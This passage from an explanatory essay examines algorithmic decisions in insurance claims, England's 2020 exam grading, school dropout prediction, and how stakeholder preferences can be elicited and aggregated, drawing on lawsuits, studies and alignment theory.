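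UnitedHealth admits that Darlene Buckner was refused a nursing home place on November 15, 2023, appealed the next day and won two days later. It also admits that Frank Perry received notice on May 10, 2023 that his coverage would end, and that the decision was overturned on May 13. He received another notice on May 15 and lost both appeals against it. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth deliberately restarts the process after patients win, which it denies. The dates are consistent with the allegation, but also with a change in the patient's condition.

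No court has found that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny anyone's care. When the company filed its answer to the lawsuit, the court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other patients.

### Does nH Predict have a 90% error rate?

The 90% figure is the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of appealed denials that are reversed. To measure how often nH Predict is wrong, researchers would have to compare the days of care it predicted with the days needed for all patients, including those who went home on time without a dispute.

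Reversals do not show what share of denials were wrong either, because most patients never appeal. Suppose that an insurer denies 10,000 claims, patients appeal 100, and 90 of those appeals succeed. Assuming that every appeal is decided correctly, the number of wrong denials could be anywhere from 90 (0.9%), if the other 9,900 denials were all correct, to 9,990 (99.9%), if they were all wrong. In general, under the same assumption, if patients appeal a fraction a of denials and win a fraction r of the appeals, the share wrongly denied lies between a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r).

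| | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Lowest share wrongly denied | Highest share wrongly denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented insurer | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| Plaintiffs' figures | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| Medicare Advantage, 2023 | 12% | 80% | 9.6% | 97.6% |

The plaintiffs' 0.2% comes from a study of a different market, the insurance plans sold to individuals under the Affordable Care Act. The official figures for Medicare Advantage, as reported by HEALTH CARE un-covered, are much higher. Insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation in 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of the denials, and more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. The newsletter also reports that federal investigators found that about 95% of appeals over skilled nursing stays succeeded, and 97% where naviHealth had handled the request. These figures make the alleged 90% believable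 as a success rate for appeals, but they do not show how many denials were wrong.

Patients who appeal probably differ from those who don't. People with strong cases have more reason to try, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the true share of wrong denials. But some very sick people with strong cases may not appeal because they have nobody to make the phone calls. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, in which case the first decision may have been reasonable given the evidence available.

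Independent doctors could instead review a random sample of all denials. If they checked 400 and found that 25% were wrong, the margin of error would be about four percentage points. The inspector general of the US health department had a sample of denials reviewed from 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers, all from one week of June 2019. The reviewers reported in 2022 that 13% of the denied requests for prior authorisation had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80%, but it still affects many patients because insurers deny millions of requests a year. The sample covered all kinds of care, so the rate for nursing homes or for naviHealth could be quite different.

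### Cost, fraud and consistency

Insurers have good reasons to question some claims. Unnecessary care uses money that could be spent on something else, and many patients would rather be at home, where the risk of infection is lower. STAT acknowledges that nursing homes made large profits for decades by keeping patients as long as possible, and some billed Medicare for care that was unnecessary or that they never gave. UnitedHealth Group points out that Congress created Medicare Advantage partly to control spending, and that regulators expect insurers to reduce unnecessary care.

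Savings do not show which days an insurer cut. In a 2022 paper, staff at Optum, the UnitedHealth division that runs naviHealth, reported average savings of more than 20% per episode of care. In the invented group of ten patients, stopping payment at the average would save 18% without removing any unnecessary days. A better test would compare similar patients with and without naviHealth, and check how many returned to hospital and how well they could look after themselves a few months later. As of 2023, naviHealth had published no study of how well nH Predict performs in practice.

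Consistency is a good reason to use software, but a weaker reason to use it the way STAT says naviHealth did. Two case managers who enter the same facts get the same estimate, whereas two doctors may disagree about when a patient can leave. But the estimate takes into account only the facts on the form. If one patient lives with a healthy spouse and another with a spouse who cannot lift her, a fair decision might treat them differently.

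An insurer can also approve claims too readily when someone else is paying. Many large US employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer to process the claims. *Employers Say United Health Double Dealt With Claims* (Brewer, 2026) reports that several of these employers, including Kraft Heinz, allege that UnitedHealth regularly approved bogus claims worth millions of dollars and collected undisclosed fees as a result. These are also allegations, but together with the Lokken case they describe opposite errors by the same company, each of which would have been profitable under the arrangement in question. Anyone judging whether claims software is aligned needs to know who pays for each kind of mistake.

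### Cigna's batch denials

The dispute over Cigna, another large US insurer, involves much simpler software called PxDx. It compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the two are not on Cigna's list of accepted matches, the system marks the claim for denial and a doctor signs off. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, 300,000 decisions take doctors about 100 hours in total.

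Cigna replied that PxDx speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and that it does not stop anyone from getting care because the check comes after treatment. The second point is true, but a patient may still have to pay the bill. A fixed rule may be good enough for a claim that is plainly not covered, and a long review would be wasteful. The rule works badly when a doctor had an unusual but sound reason for ordering a test, which a human reviewer is supposed to notice.

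Patients sued Cigna, and on October 30, 2026 they asked a federal court in California to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The question of whether a doctor has made a decision by signing after about a second is similar to the question in Lokken, although PxDx does not predict anything about the patient.

### Medicare's own trial

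Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, requires prior authorisation for few services. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, the agency in charge of Medicare, began the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, a six-year trial in six states. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a limited list of treatments that the agency considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes for wounds and some implanted nerve stimulators. Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request.

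The trial removes the private insurer but keeps a similar incentive, because the agency pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent. If a treatment costs $10,000 and the company's share is 10%, the company earns $1,000 by refusing it, whether or not the patient needed it. The agency can adjust payments for review quality, but it must first find the mistakes. If it detects one wrong refusal in ten, the penalty for each one detected must be about ten times the fee to make wrong refusals unprofitable on average.

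Lower spending would therefore be weak evidence that WISeR works. The agency would learn more by having independent clinicians check a random sample of refusals and approvals and by tracking what happened to the patients who were refused.

### Claims that take longer to pay

Insurers also use software to decide which claims to investigate for fraud. Honest customers share the goal of catching fraud, since it raises everyone's premiums, but some of them are wrongly investigated. Suppose 200 of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the software flags 80% of those and 5% of the honest ones. It flags 160 fraudulent claims and 490 honest ones, so about three quarters of the people under investigation have done nothing wrong. The insurer may consider this a success, because it avoids paying 160 false claims and the honest customers eventually get their money, but those customers may have to live with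 a damaged roof while they wait.

In *Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Chicago in 2022, Black homeowners allege that State Farm's automated claims processing, including its fraud screening, subjects Black customers to more scrutiny and delay than White ones. They cite a survey of about 800 of the company's customers in the Midwest, in which Black homeowners were 39% more likely to report having to submit extra paperwork. State Farm denies discriminating. In September 2023 a judge dismissed some of the claims but allowed a disparate impact claim under federal housing law to proceed, without ruling on whether the allegations are true.

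The survey is a reasonable basis for questions, but it cannot show that software caused the difference. The customers may have had different kinds of damage, and human claims handlers may have asked for the extra documents. State Farm's records would be much better evidence, because they could show which claims the software flagged and how long similar unflagged claims took.

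## What can a prediction about a student justify?

NaviHealth's software used the average stay of past patients as the expectation for one patient. In the summer of 2020, England did something similar with exam grades. The government had cancelled exams because of the coronavirus, so Ofqual, the exams regulator, decided to predict the grade each student would have received and award that. The stakes were highest for A levels, which most university applicants take at 18 and which are graded from A* to E.

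### How the 2020 algorithm worked

For each student in each subject, teachers submitted the grade they thought the student would have achieved and the student's rank in the class. Research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they estimate grades, and the estimates turned out to be generous. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) calculates that the share of A* grades would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9% if the estimates had stood. Ministers had told Ofqual to keep national results as similar as possible to those of earlier years, so for most classes the algorithm used the teachers' rankings but not their grades.

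It then worked out how many of each grade a school should get. Ofqual illustrates the steps with a school that entered 35 students for a subject:

- **Past results.** Over the previous three years, 6.7% of the school's students in the subject got an A*.
- **Prior attainment.** National records show how students with different results at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, went on to do at A level. In the example, 36.1% of students in the top tenth at GCSE got an A*, but only 0.5% of those in the fifth tenth. At these national rates, 5.2% of the school's past students and 6.5% of its 2020 students would get an A*.
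- **Adjustment.** The 2020 class therefore looked 1.3 percentage points stronger. Ofqual could match only 89% of the class to GCSE records, so it applied 89% of the difference. The predicted share of A* grades was 6.7 + 0.89 × (6.5 − 5.2) = 7.9%.
- **Ranking.** Since 7.9% of 35 is 2.8, the top three students in the teachers' ranking got an A*. The next five got an A, and so on down the list.
- **National boundaries.** Ofqual placed all students on a common scale, according to how securely they fell within their grade, and moved the boundaries to bring national results close to a national prediction.

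In general, the predicted share at or above a grade was c + r × (q − p), where c is the school's past share, p and q are the shares expected from past and current students' GCSE results, and r is the lower of the two groups' match rates. A student's own work affected the result only through the teacher's ranking, and her GCSE results counted only as part of the class's results.

Small classes were an exception because their past results are a poor guide. Ofqual measured class size by the harmonic mean of the number of current students (n) and the number of past students in its data (m), which is 1 / (0.5/n + 0.5/m). If the result was below 5, students received their teachers' grades. The weight given to those grades fell steadily between 5 and 15, and was zero above 15. A class of 5 with 15 past students has a harmonic mean of 7.5, so the teachers' grades counted for 75%.

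### A strong student in a class of ten

A class of 10 with 30 past students has a harmonic mean of exactly 15, so its teachers' grades had no effect on its results. Suppose none of those past students got an A*, and half were in the fifth decile at GCSE and half in the seventh. This year's class is similar except for one student, who was in the top decile. Her teachers rank her first and expect her to get an A*.

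With Ofqual's example rates, the expected A* share is 0.3% for the past students and 3.9% for this class. If every student has GCSE records, the school's predicted share is 0 + (3.9 − 0.3) = 3.6%. The first of ten students occupies the top 10% of the class. The algorithm used the midpoint of that range, so she needed a predicted share of at least 5% to get an A*.

| A* grades among the 30 past students | Students from the top tenth in this year's class | Predicted A* share | Does the top-ranked student get an A*? |
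|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.6% | No |
| 0 | 2 | 7.1% | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 13.6% | Yes |

Her teachers could not rank her any higher, and their estimate of an A* had no effect. She would have got the grade if one of her classmates had done better at GCSE two years earlier, or if she had attended a school with the same GCSE results but three past A* grades. Only the final national adjustment could still have helped her, by lowering the A* boundary far enough.

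### The results and the reversal

The algorithm largely met its national aim. The share of A-level grades at A or above was 27.6%, compared with 25.2% in 2019, and would have been 37.7% under the teachers' estimates. The algorithm lowered 39.1% of 718,276 grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more.

Ofqual had a serious argument for adjusting the teachers' grades. Some schools were more generous than others, so accepting every estimate would have penalised students whose teachers were strict. Ofqual also tested the method on 2019 data, and in 51 of 55 subjects it predicted more than 90% of students' results to within one grade. Ofqual considered this broadly comparable to the consistency of ordinary exam marking.

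But one grade can decide a university place, and the accuracy figures assume that the teachers' rankings were correct. The comparison with marking also leaves out which students the errors affect. A careless examiner can undermark a student at any school, whereas the algorithm's errors fell predictably on strong students at schools with weak past results.

The exception for small classes created another inequality. In Latin, where most classes were small, the share of A* grades was 19.2 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with 0.2 points in mathematics. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 points at independent schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. These changes vary from year to year, but differences in class size probably explain part of the gap.

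Students received their results on 13 August. Two days later, Ofqual published rules for using mock exam grades in appeals and then withdrew them, according to a UK Parliament transcript of a committee hearing. On 17 August, it abandoned the algorithm and gave each student the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated grade. FE Week's *Confirmed* reports that Scotland had already switched to teachers' grades, and that Wales and Northern Ireland announced similar changes that morning.

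In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual*, Taylor (2020) apologised for the anguish and loss of public confidence, and accepted that appeals had placed a burden on teachers. In *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results*, the education secretary, Williamson (2020), said that the process had produced more unfairness than appeals could reasonably resolve.

The reversal did not solve the original problem, because it gave an advantage to students with generous teachers. Neither method could fully satisfy a student's claim to be judged on her own work, since there were no exams to mark. Ofqual offered exams in the autumn, but many students needed their grades before then to take up a university place.

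### Can a language model mark the work itself?

Automated essay scoring seems to avoid this problem because the software scores what the student wrote. Older systems learn from essays that people have already marked, while an LLM can work from a written marking scheme. Researchers usually judge both by how closely their scores match human markers' scores.

The choice of measure affects how good the software looks. Suppose that human markers give 100 essays scores of 2 (20 essays), 3 (40), 4 (30) and 5 (10). Software that gives every essay a 3 is within one point of the human score 90% of the time, even though it cannot tell a good essay from a bad one. A common alternative, quadratic weighted kappa, divides the average squared disagreement by the average expected by chance and subtracts the result from one, which gives this software a score of zero.

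For *Examining the responsible use of zero-shot AI approaches to scoring essays* (2024), Johnson and Zhang had GPT-4o mark about 13,000 essays by US school students. The model gave lower scores than the human markers on average, and the gap was larger for Asian American students. Adding the same number of points to every score would correct the lower average but leave the difference between groups. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how well the newest models mark.

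Agreement with human markers is also a limited test, because those markers may reward length or neat phrasing over a good argument. Researchers could use the résumé study's method and create pairs of essays in which one is better for a known reason, such as a correct inference in place of a false one. Even a perfect marker would measure only the essay, which the student may have had help writing.

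### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

Schools also use predictions to decide which students to help. A mistake in this use usually harms a student less than a lowered grade does, but the prediction is useful only if the help works.

Wisconsin launched its Dropout Early Warning System in 2012 to reduce racial disparities in achievement and raise graduation rates. It estimates how likely each student in grades six to nine, roughly ages 11 to 15, is to graduate. According to *Identifying At-Risk K-12 Students in Multimodal Online Environments* (2020), the system's developers tried many models and averaged the predictions of the best ones.

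In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) evaluated the system using nearly ten years of data and found that it accurately sorted students by their risk of dropping out. It may also have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the data could not rule out that it had no benefit.

They also questioned whether schools needed individual scores. Dropout in Wisconsin depends heavily on a student's school and district, and they argue that using only those two facts to choose whom to help could work just as well, even if the individual predictions are very accurate.

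An invented example shows how this is possible. Ten schools have 100 students each. At two of them, 40 students will drop out, and at each of the other eight, 5 will. If the state can support 200 students, it can support everyone at the two worst schools and reach 80 of the 120 future dropouts. An individual score does better only if more than 80 of its 200 highest-risk students are future dropouts. Supporting whole schools also lets the state improve something all the students share, such as the teaching, and avoids labelling anyone, but the 40 future dropouts at the other schools get no support.

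Other evidence on warning systems is more encouraging. *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that these systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. Because the programme also gave students advice, the trial doesn't show how much the predictions contributed.

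### Predicting an outcome and changing it

A dropout score estimates the probability that a student will drop out. To decide whom to help, a school needs to know how much the help would reduce that probability. The benefit of tutoring, for example, is the probability of dropping out without it minus the probability with it, and an accurate dropout score estimates at most the first of these.

Suppose a school can tutor 100 students. One group of 100 has an 80% risk of dropping out, mostly because they have to earn money for their families, and tutoring lowers the risk only to 78%. Another group of 100 has a 30% risk because they are failing algebra, and tutoring lowers it to 15%. Tutoring the first group prevents 2 dropouts, and tutoring the second prevents 15. If the school chose students by risk score, it would tutor the first group even if the scores were perfectly accurate. Those students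 may have the stronger claim to help, but they need money or flexible hours.

More data of the same kind will not reveal this difference. The school could find it by offering tutoring to a random half of each group and comparing graduation rates. Past records are less reliable, because students tutored in earlier years may have been more motivated, or in more trouble, than the others.

Knowing what works is not enough if nobody acts on it. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial in which some caseworkers could see which job programme was likely to help each unemployed client most, but they largely ignored the recommendations.

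### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base decisions about that person on the prediction. Their paper, *Against Predictive Optimization*, examines eight systems that developers claim are accurate, efficient and fair, and argues that the same objections apply to all eight.

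Wang and colleagues point out that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision, as the tutoring example shows. Social outcomes are also hard to predict, because a student's future depends partly on events that have not happened yet, such as an illness or a move. They add that developers measure what is easy to measure, that the training data often come from a different population than the one the system is used on, and that people change their behaviour in response to the system.

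They also see a conflict between efficiency and the right to challenge a decision. A system saves money by deciding many cases without a close review of each one, but a proper appeal requires that review. England's experience supports this point, since the work of handling appeals would have fallen on the teachers whose grades the algorithm had set aside.

Wang and colleagues conclude that developers should have to show that such a system is not harmful before anyone uses it. That requirement seems right for a system that denies someone a university place. It is stricter than necessary for a warning that leads only to a friendly conversation with a counsellor, provided the school does not also use the score to steer students away from difficult courses. The objections also do not address how decisions would be made without the system, which is usually by a person's unaided judgement.

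### Do statistical rules beat human judgement?

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl argued that statistical rules predict people's behaviour at least as well as experts do, and the evidence since then has mostly supported him. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews this evidence. The earliest study Meehl found dates from 1928, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave prisoners in Illinois one point for each of 21 favourable facts, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

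Two later reviews combined many such comparisons:

| Review | Predictions compared | Statistical or mechanical rule better | About equal | Expert better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and colleagues (2000) | 136 | 46% | 48% | under 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006) | 48 | 52% | 38% | 10% |

Recht argues that the rules beat the experts almost by definition. The comparisons give the expert and the rule the same information, allow only a few outcomes, and measure both by their average success. The best prediction for people with identical records then depends only on how often the outcome occurs among them.

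Suppose ten students have identical records and three will drop out. A common measure of error, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a dropout and 0 for anyone else. Predicting 30% for all ten gives an error of 0.21. If a counsellor instead guesses which three will drop out, predicting 100% for them and 0% for the rest, her error is 0.42 on average. If two of her three are right, her error is 0.20, slightly lower than from predicting 30% for everyone. She can do that reliably only if she knows something that is not in the records.

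Meehl accepted that experts sometimes know something a statistical prediction misses. His example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken his leg. A prediction based on past Fridays will be wrong this week, and anyone who has seen the cast will know it. But Meehl argued that experts often think they have found such an exception when they haven't, so someone should count how often they are right when they overrule the prediction.

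This is a good reply to a counsellor who trusts her instincts, but a weaker defence of the 2020 algorithm, because the teachers and the algorithm had different information. Teachers had seen two years of each student's work, while the algorithm had the school's past results, so it made sense for Ofqual to keep the teachers' rankings. Ofqual's mistake was to let past results decide how many students could get each grade, however good the evidence about an individual.

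Recht also stresses that the rules become less accurate as the population changes, that experts who rely on them may lose their skills, and that a person affected by a decision cares more about her own case than about the average. He quotes the complaint by Wang and colleagues that predicting which defendants will reoffend does nothing to reveal better interventions. This complaint is compatible with Meehl's evidence, which concerns whether rules or experts predict better, because Wang and colleagues doubt that a prediction is the right basis for the decision.

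### When is a better prediction worth its cost?

A school district with extra money could buy a more accurate model or pay counsellors to see more students. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare these options by how much each increases the share of the worst-off people a programme finds. The prediction-access ratio is the gain from checking more people divided by the gain from predicting better. Checking more people is the better investment unless its cost divided by the cost of better prediction exceeds this ratio.

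Suppose a district wants to find the 200 students doing worst out of 1,000, and its predictions explain 25% of the variation in outcomes. The figures below come from the researchers' simplest model, which assumes that outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves.

| Option | Students checked | Variation explained | Worst-off students found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current programme | 200 | 25% | 87 |
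| More counsellors | 400 | 25% | 138 |
| Better model | 200 | 45% | 109 |

Doubling the number of checks finds 51 more students, about 2.3 times as many as the better model's 22. The district should hire the counsellors unless they cost more than 2.3 times as much as the better model.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that small improvements in prediction are most valuable when a model explains almost none or almost all of the variation in outcomes. Most current systems explain around 20%, and at that level checking more people usually helps more than improving the prediction. Data on hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers gave similar results. The analysis assumes that checking someone who doesn't need help does no harm. That may be false if teachers expect less of a student after a warning.

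Students may also leave school while we wait for more data about them. Suppose 20 students each have a 50% chance of leaving in any year. A model with two more years of attendance and test results will probably be more accurate, but on average only 5 of the 20 will still be there to help. In *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions*, Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe (2025) show that the ranking of those who remain can get worse even as each individual prediction improves, because the students at highest risk are the easiest to identify and the first to leave, and the rest are harder to tell apart. In their model, the case for acting early on a rough prediction is strongest when risks are very unequal or when there is enough money to help many people.

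## Can the people affected say what they want, and can their answers be combined?

A school district that compares extra counsellors with a better model has already decided to look for the students who are doing worst. Parents, teachers and students might prefer another aim, such as preventing as many dropouts as possible. The district could ask them, but it would have to decide whom to ask, what to ask, and how to combine the answers if people disagree.

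### Six things a system could follow

"What people want" can mean several things. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six possible goals of alignment. Suppose a woman applies for a $10,000 loan to buy a delivery van, and the lender's software refuses anyone with an estimated default risk of 10% or more. The table shows what each goal might mean for her and for the lender.

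| The system follows | For the applicant | For the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Lend her $10,000 | Refuse everyone at 10% or above |
| Expressed intentions | Get her a van she can work with | Make profitable loans within the law |
| Revealed preferences | Offer an expensive loan, because she took one before | Favour the kind of people its loan officers used to approve |
| Informed (or ideal) preferences | Lend her $6,000, because a cheaper van would do | Approve some people it used to refuse, because they would have repaid |
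| Interests | Refuse her if she would probably default | Keep the lender solvent for years |
| Values | Treat her fairly and give her a reason | Do not profit from loans that ruin borrowers |

Instructions are the easiest thing to give a computer, but it will follow them literally, as happened to King Midas when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A system that understood intentions would avoid that mistake, but it could still harm people if the intentions were bad, for example if a lender wanted to trap its customers in fees.

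Revealed preferences are what people's behaviour suggests they want. Developers like them because lenders and shops already record behaviour. But Gabriel points out that many different preferences can explain the same behaviour. A woman who took a loan at 30% may not have minded the price, may not have known about a cheaper loan, or may have been refused one. People also adapt to their circumstances. After years of refusals, she may stop applying to banks, and software that relies on her behaviour may then treat payday lenders as her preference.

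Informed preferences are what someone would want if they had the facts and reasoned well. They correct some of these errors, but nobody can observe them, so someone has to judge what the applicant would have wanted. Better information also doesn't make a person's aims decent. For example, a lender that understood its customers perfectly might exploit them more effectively.

People disagree less about interests, since almost everyone counts health, security and education as good for a person. A system that served a loan applicant's interests would not approve a loan that would ruin her financially. But it might refuse a loan whose risks she understands and wants to take, and it would still need some way to weigh her interests against the lender's.

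Gabriel favours values, in the form of moral principles, partly because a principle can combine the other goals. For example, the lender could follow the applicant's wishes unless the loan would probably harm her or someone else. This approach leaves open which principles to use and who should choose them.

### Why no specification is complete

Even if the lender and the applicant agreed on a goal, nobody could write down what it requires in every case. Economists and lawyers know this problem from contracts, in which a principal, such as an employer, asks an agent, such as an employee, to act on the principal's behalf. A complete contract would state the agent's reward for every action in every situation, so that serving the principal always earned the agent the highest reward.

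*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why complete contracts hardly ever exist. The parties cannot foresee everything, and writing down what they do foresee takes time and money. Some facts cannot be proved in court. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Even a simple contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

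People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and customs fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a worker and a robot, each rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes, while the worker walks around it because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed.

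The same can happen with the lender's 10% rule. A loan officer who learns that a thief ran up the debts on an applicant's record will probably ignore them, even though the rule has no exception for theft. A credit score will still reflect them unless a developer anticipated the case.

Adding a rule for each new case does not solve the problem. The worker should break the vase if the boxes contain equipment for an injured patient. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that writing a community's norms into a machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract. They propose building machines that can work out what the community would consider wrong in each situation.

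LLMs weaken the contrast somewhat, because their training text describes many customs. Given an applicant's letter about the theft, an LLM may well identify why it matters. But the developer still has to decide whose customs the model should follow when communities differ. And most lenders use statistical scores, which don't incorporate this background knowledge of customs.

According to contract theory, strongly rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure can also draw effort away from the parts that are not. Paying teachers by their students' test scores encourages them to teach to the test, so a fixed salary may work better. The call centre could likewise rely less on its proxy, the retention score, for example by rejecting only the applicants most likely to leave and choosing among the others in some other way.

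### Asking people to decide cases

People who can't state a complete rule may still be able to say what should happen in particular cases, and researchers can look for a rule that fits their answers. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this in WeBuildAI, a 2019 project with a food-donation service in Pittsburgh. The service's volunteers collect surplus food and drive it to organisations that feed people. Someone has to choose which organisation gets each donation, and the neediest may be a long drive away.

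Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the service's staff each built a model of their own views, for example by choosing between pairs of possible recipients. The models could then vote for them on each donation. Participants were confident that the models represented their beliefs, and the researchers reported that taking part made the process fairer and improved the distribution of food. Taking part also revealed inconsistencies in how staff had been choosing recipients.

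In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors. Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public about these exchanges. One group suggested which facts about patients would be acceptable to use. Another chose between invented patients who differed in age, drinking habits and other health problems. The researchers turned these choices into a weight for each type of patient. In simulations, the weights clearly changed who received a kidney, but their exact sizes mattered little as long as the order of the patient types stayed the same.

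The United States uses similar judgements to rank patients for donated lungs. Each patient's score adds up factors such as medical urgency and distance. The weights given to these factors draw on an exercise in which anyone could compare pairs of factors and say which should matter more.

### Asking about outcomes

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues object that questions about individual patients confuse means with ends (*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, 2026). A respondent who always chooses the younger patient may not realise how many older patients would die under a rule based on those answers. The researchers therefore asked people to compare the results of whole systems for allocating donor hearts, then used a computer to find a policy that would produce the results those people preferred.

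In each question, respondents compared two options on six outcomes, and could choose either one or call it too close to decide. In one question, option B gave more extra years of life per donor heart than option A (10.4 versus 9.7) and higher one-year survival on the waiting list (67.4% versus 53.5%). But the share of patients from disadvantaged communities who got a transplant was lower under option B (57.2% versus 62.6%).

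The method assumes that a person's overall score for a policy is a weighted sum of its outcomes. Suppose there were only two outcomes, life years and waiting-list survival, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with weights w and 1 − w. Someone who prefers a policy with 0.8 for life years and 0.4 for survival to one with 0.5 and 0.8 must give life years a weight above 0.57. If she then prefers 0.6 and 0.8 to 0.7 and 0.4, the weight must be below 0.8. Each answer narrows the range of possible weights, and the computer chooses questions that narrow it quickly. With six outcomes, it needed about 40 questions per person.

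Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey. On average, they gave life years a weight of 0.37, waiting-list survival 0.28 and the transplant rate 0.12. They gave the two measures of fairness to disadvantaged patients about 0.1 each, and distance 0.04. Zilberstein and colleagues then used these weights to train an allocation policy and tested it in a simulation based on US transplant records from April to December 2019.

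| | Current US policy | Always maximise life years gained | Policy based on the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra life years per donor heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplanted within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, biologically hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
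| Average distance (miles) | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score, where perfect foresight gives 1 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The survey-based policy did much better than the current one. Maximising life years alone raised the score from 0.66 to 0.92, so most of the improvement did not require a survey. The respondents' other priorities mainly changed which patients benefited, especially those from disadvantaged communities.

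The score also measures success by the respondents' average weights, so a policy designed around those weights was likely to do well. Patients on the waiting list might choose different weights. The respondents also disagreed with each other. The standard deviation of their weights for patients who are biologically hard to match was 0.16, which was larger than the average weight.

Questions about outcomes also miss objections to how decisions are made. Some people think a patient's drinking habits should never count, no matter how many lives considering them would save. Respondents can express that view when they can reject drinking as a factor, as in the kidney study, but not when they can only compare survival rates.

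### Do people give the same answer twice?

Researchers usually ask each person only once, which works if the answers are stable. Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking the same people, in ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should get a kidney. Only the order of presentation changed. In controversial cases, participants changed their answers around 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult.

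Answers also depend on how a question describes the choice. Gabriel cites psychological research showing this, and adds that a person's preferences can be inconsistent. For example, someone may prefer A to B and B to C, but C to A.

The heart study suggests that random changes of mind may do limited harm to a policy's overall results. After learning each person's weights, Zilberstein and colleagues asked ten more questions, and the weights correctly predicted 75.8% of the answers. Most of the errors involved options that the weights scored almost equally, and counting those predictions as correct raised the figure to 91.2%. LLMs that also read respondents' explanations did no better. For the 13 people who gave explanations, the best LLM method predicted 79.2% of answers, while the weights predicted 82.3%.

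If a respondent thinks two policies are almost equally good, it matters little to her which one the system adopts. But the choice may matter a great deal to two patients with similar claims, because which of them the system favors could depend on the day respondents took the survey.

Surveying more people tends to reduce random error, but it does not remove the effects of adaptation. If most members of a group have learned to expect little, a larger survey will only measure their low expectations more precisely.

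### Whom to ask

The people with the most at stake are often not the easiest to reach. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) interviewed 40 people about software that suggests candidates to recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment agency where Kaya works. They wanted to know what fairness meant to each side and how to measure it.

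The 40 participants included 10 recruiters and 16 other employees of the agency, but only 9 job seekers and 5 companies. Most of the companies the researchers approached had no time or no interest. An uneven mix is not a serious fault in interviews meant to collect different experiences, because one person can describe a problem nobody else has noticed. But in a vote, the agency's staff would have outnumbered the others 26 to 14.

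To find job seekers, Kaya and Bogers first surveyed people who had agreed to let the agency contact them. Of the 246 who replied, 74 said they had experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work, and the reason they most often suspected was their age. This is not a reliable estimate for all job seekers, because people who have given up looking are unlikely to be on the agency's list. A lender similarly has no repayment records for the people it refused.

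Equal numbers from each group would not solve the problem either, because some groups have more at stake than others. Kaya and Bogers stress that unfairness can deprive a job seeker of an opportunity, a more severe harm than the other groups usually face. That could justify giving job seekers more say, but someone would have to decide how much more.

### When majority votes go in a circle

Even if the right people give stable answers, there may be no rule that a majority prefers to each of the others. Suppose volunteers, recipient organisations and donors at a food-donation service have one vote each on three rules for allocating deliveries: to the nearest organisation, to the neediest one, or to each organisation in turn.

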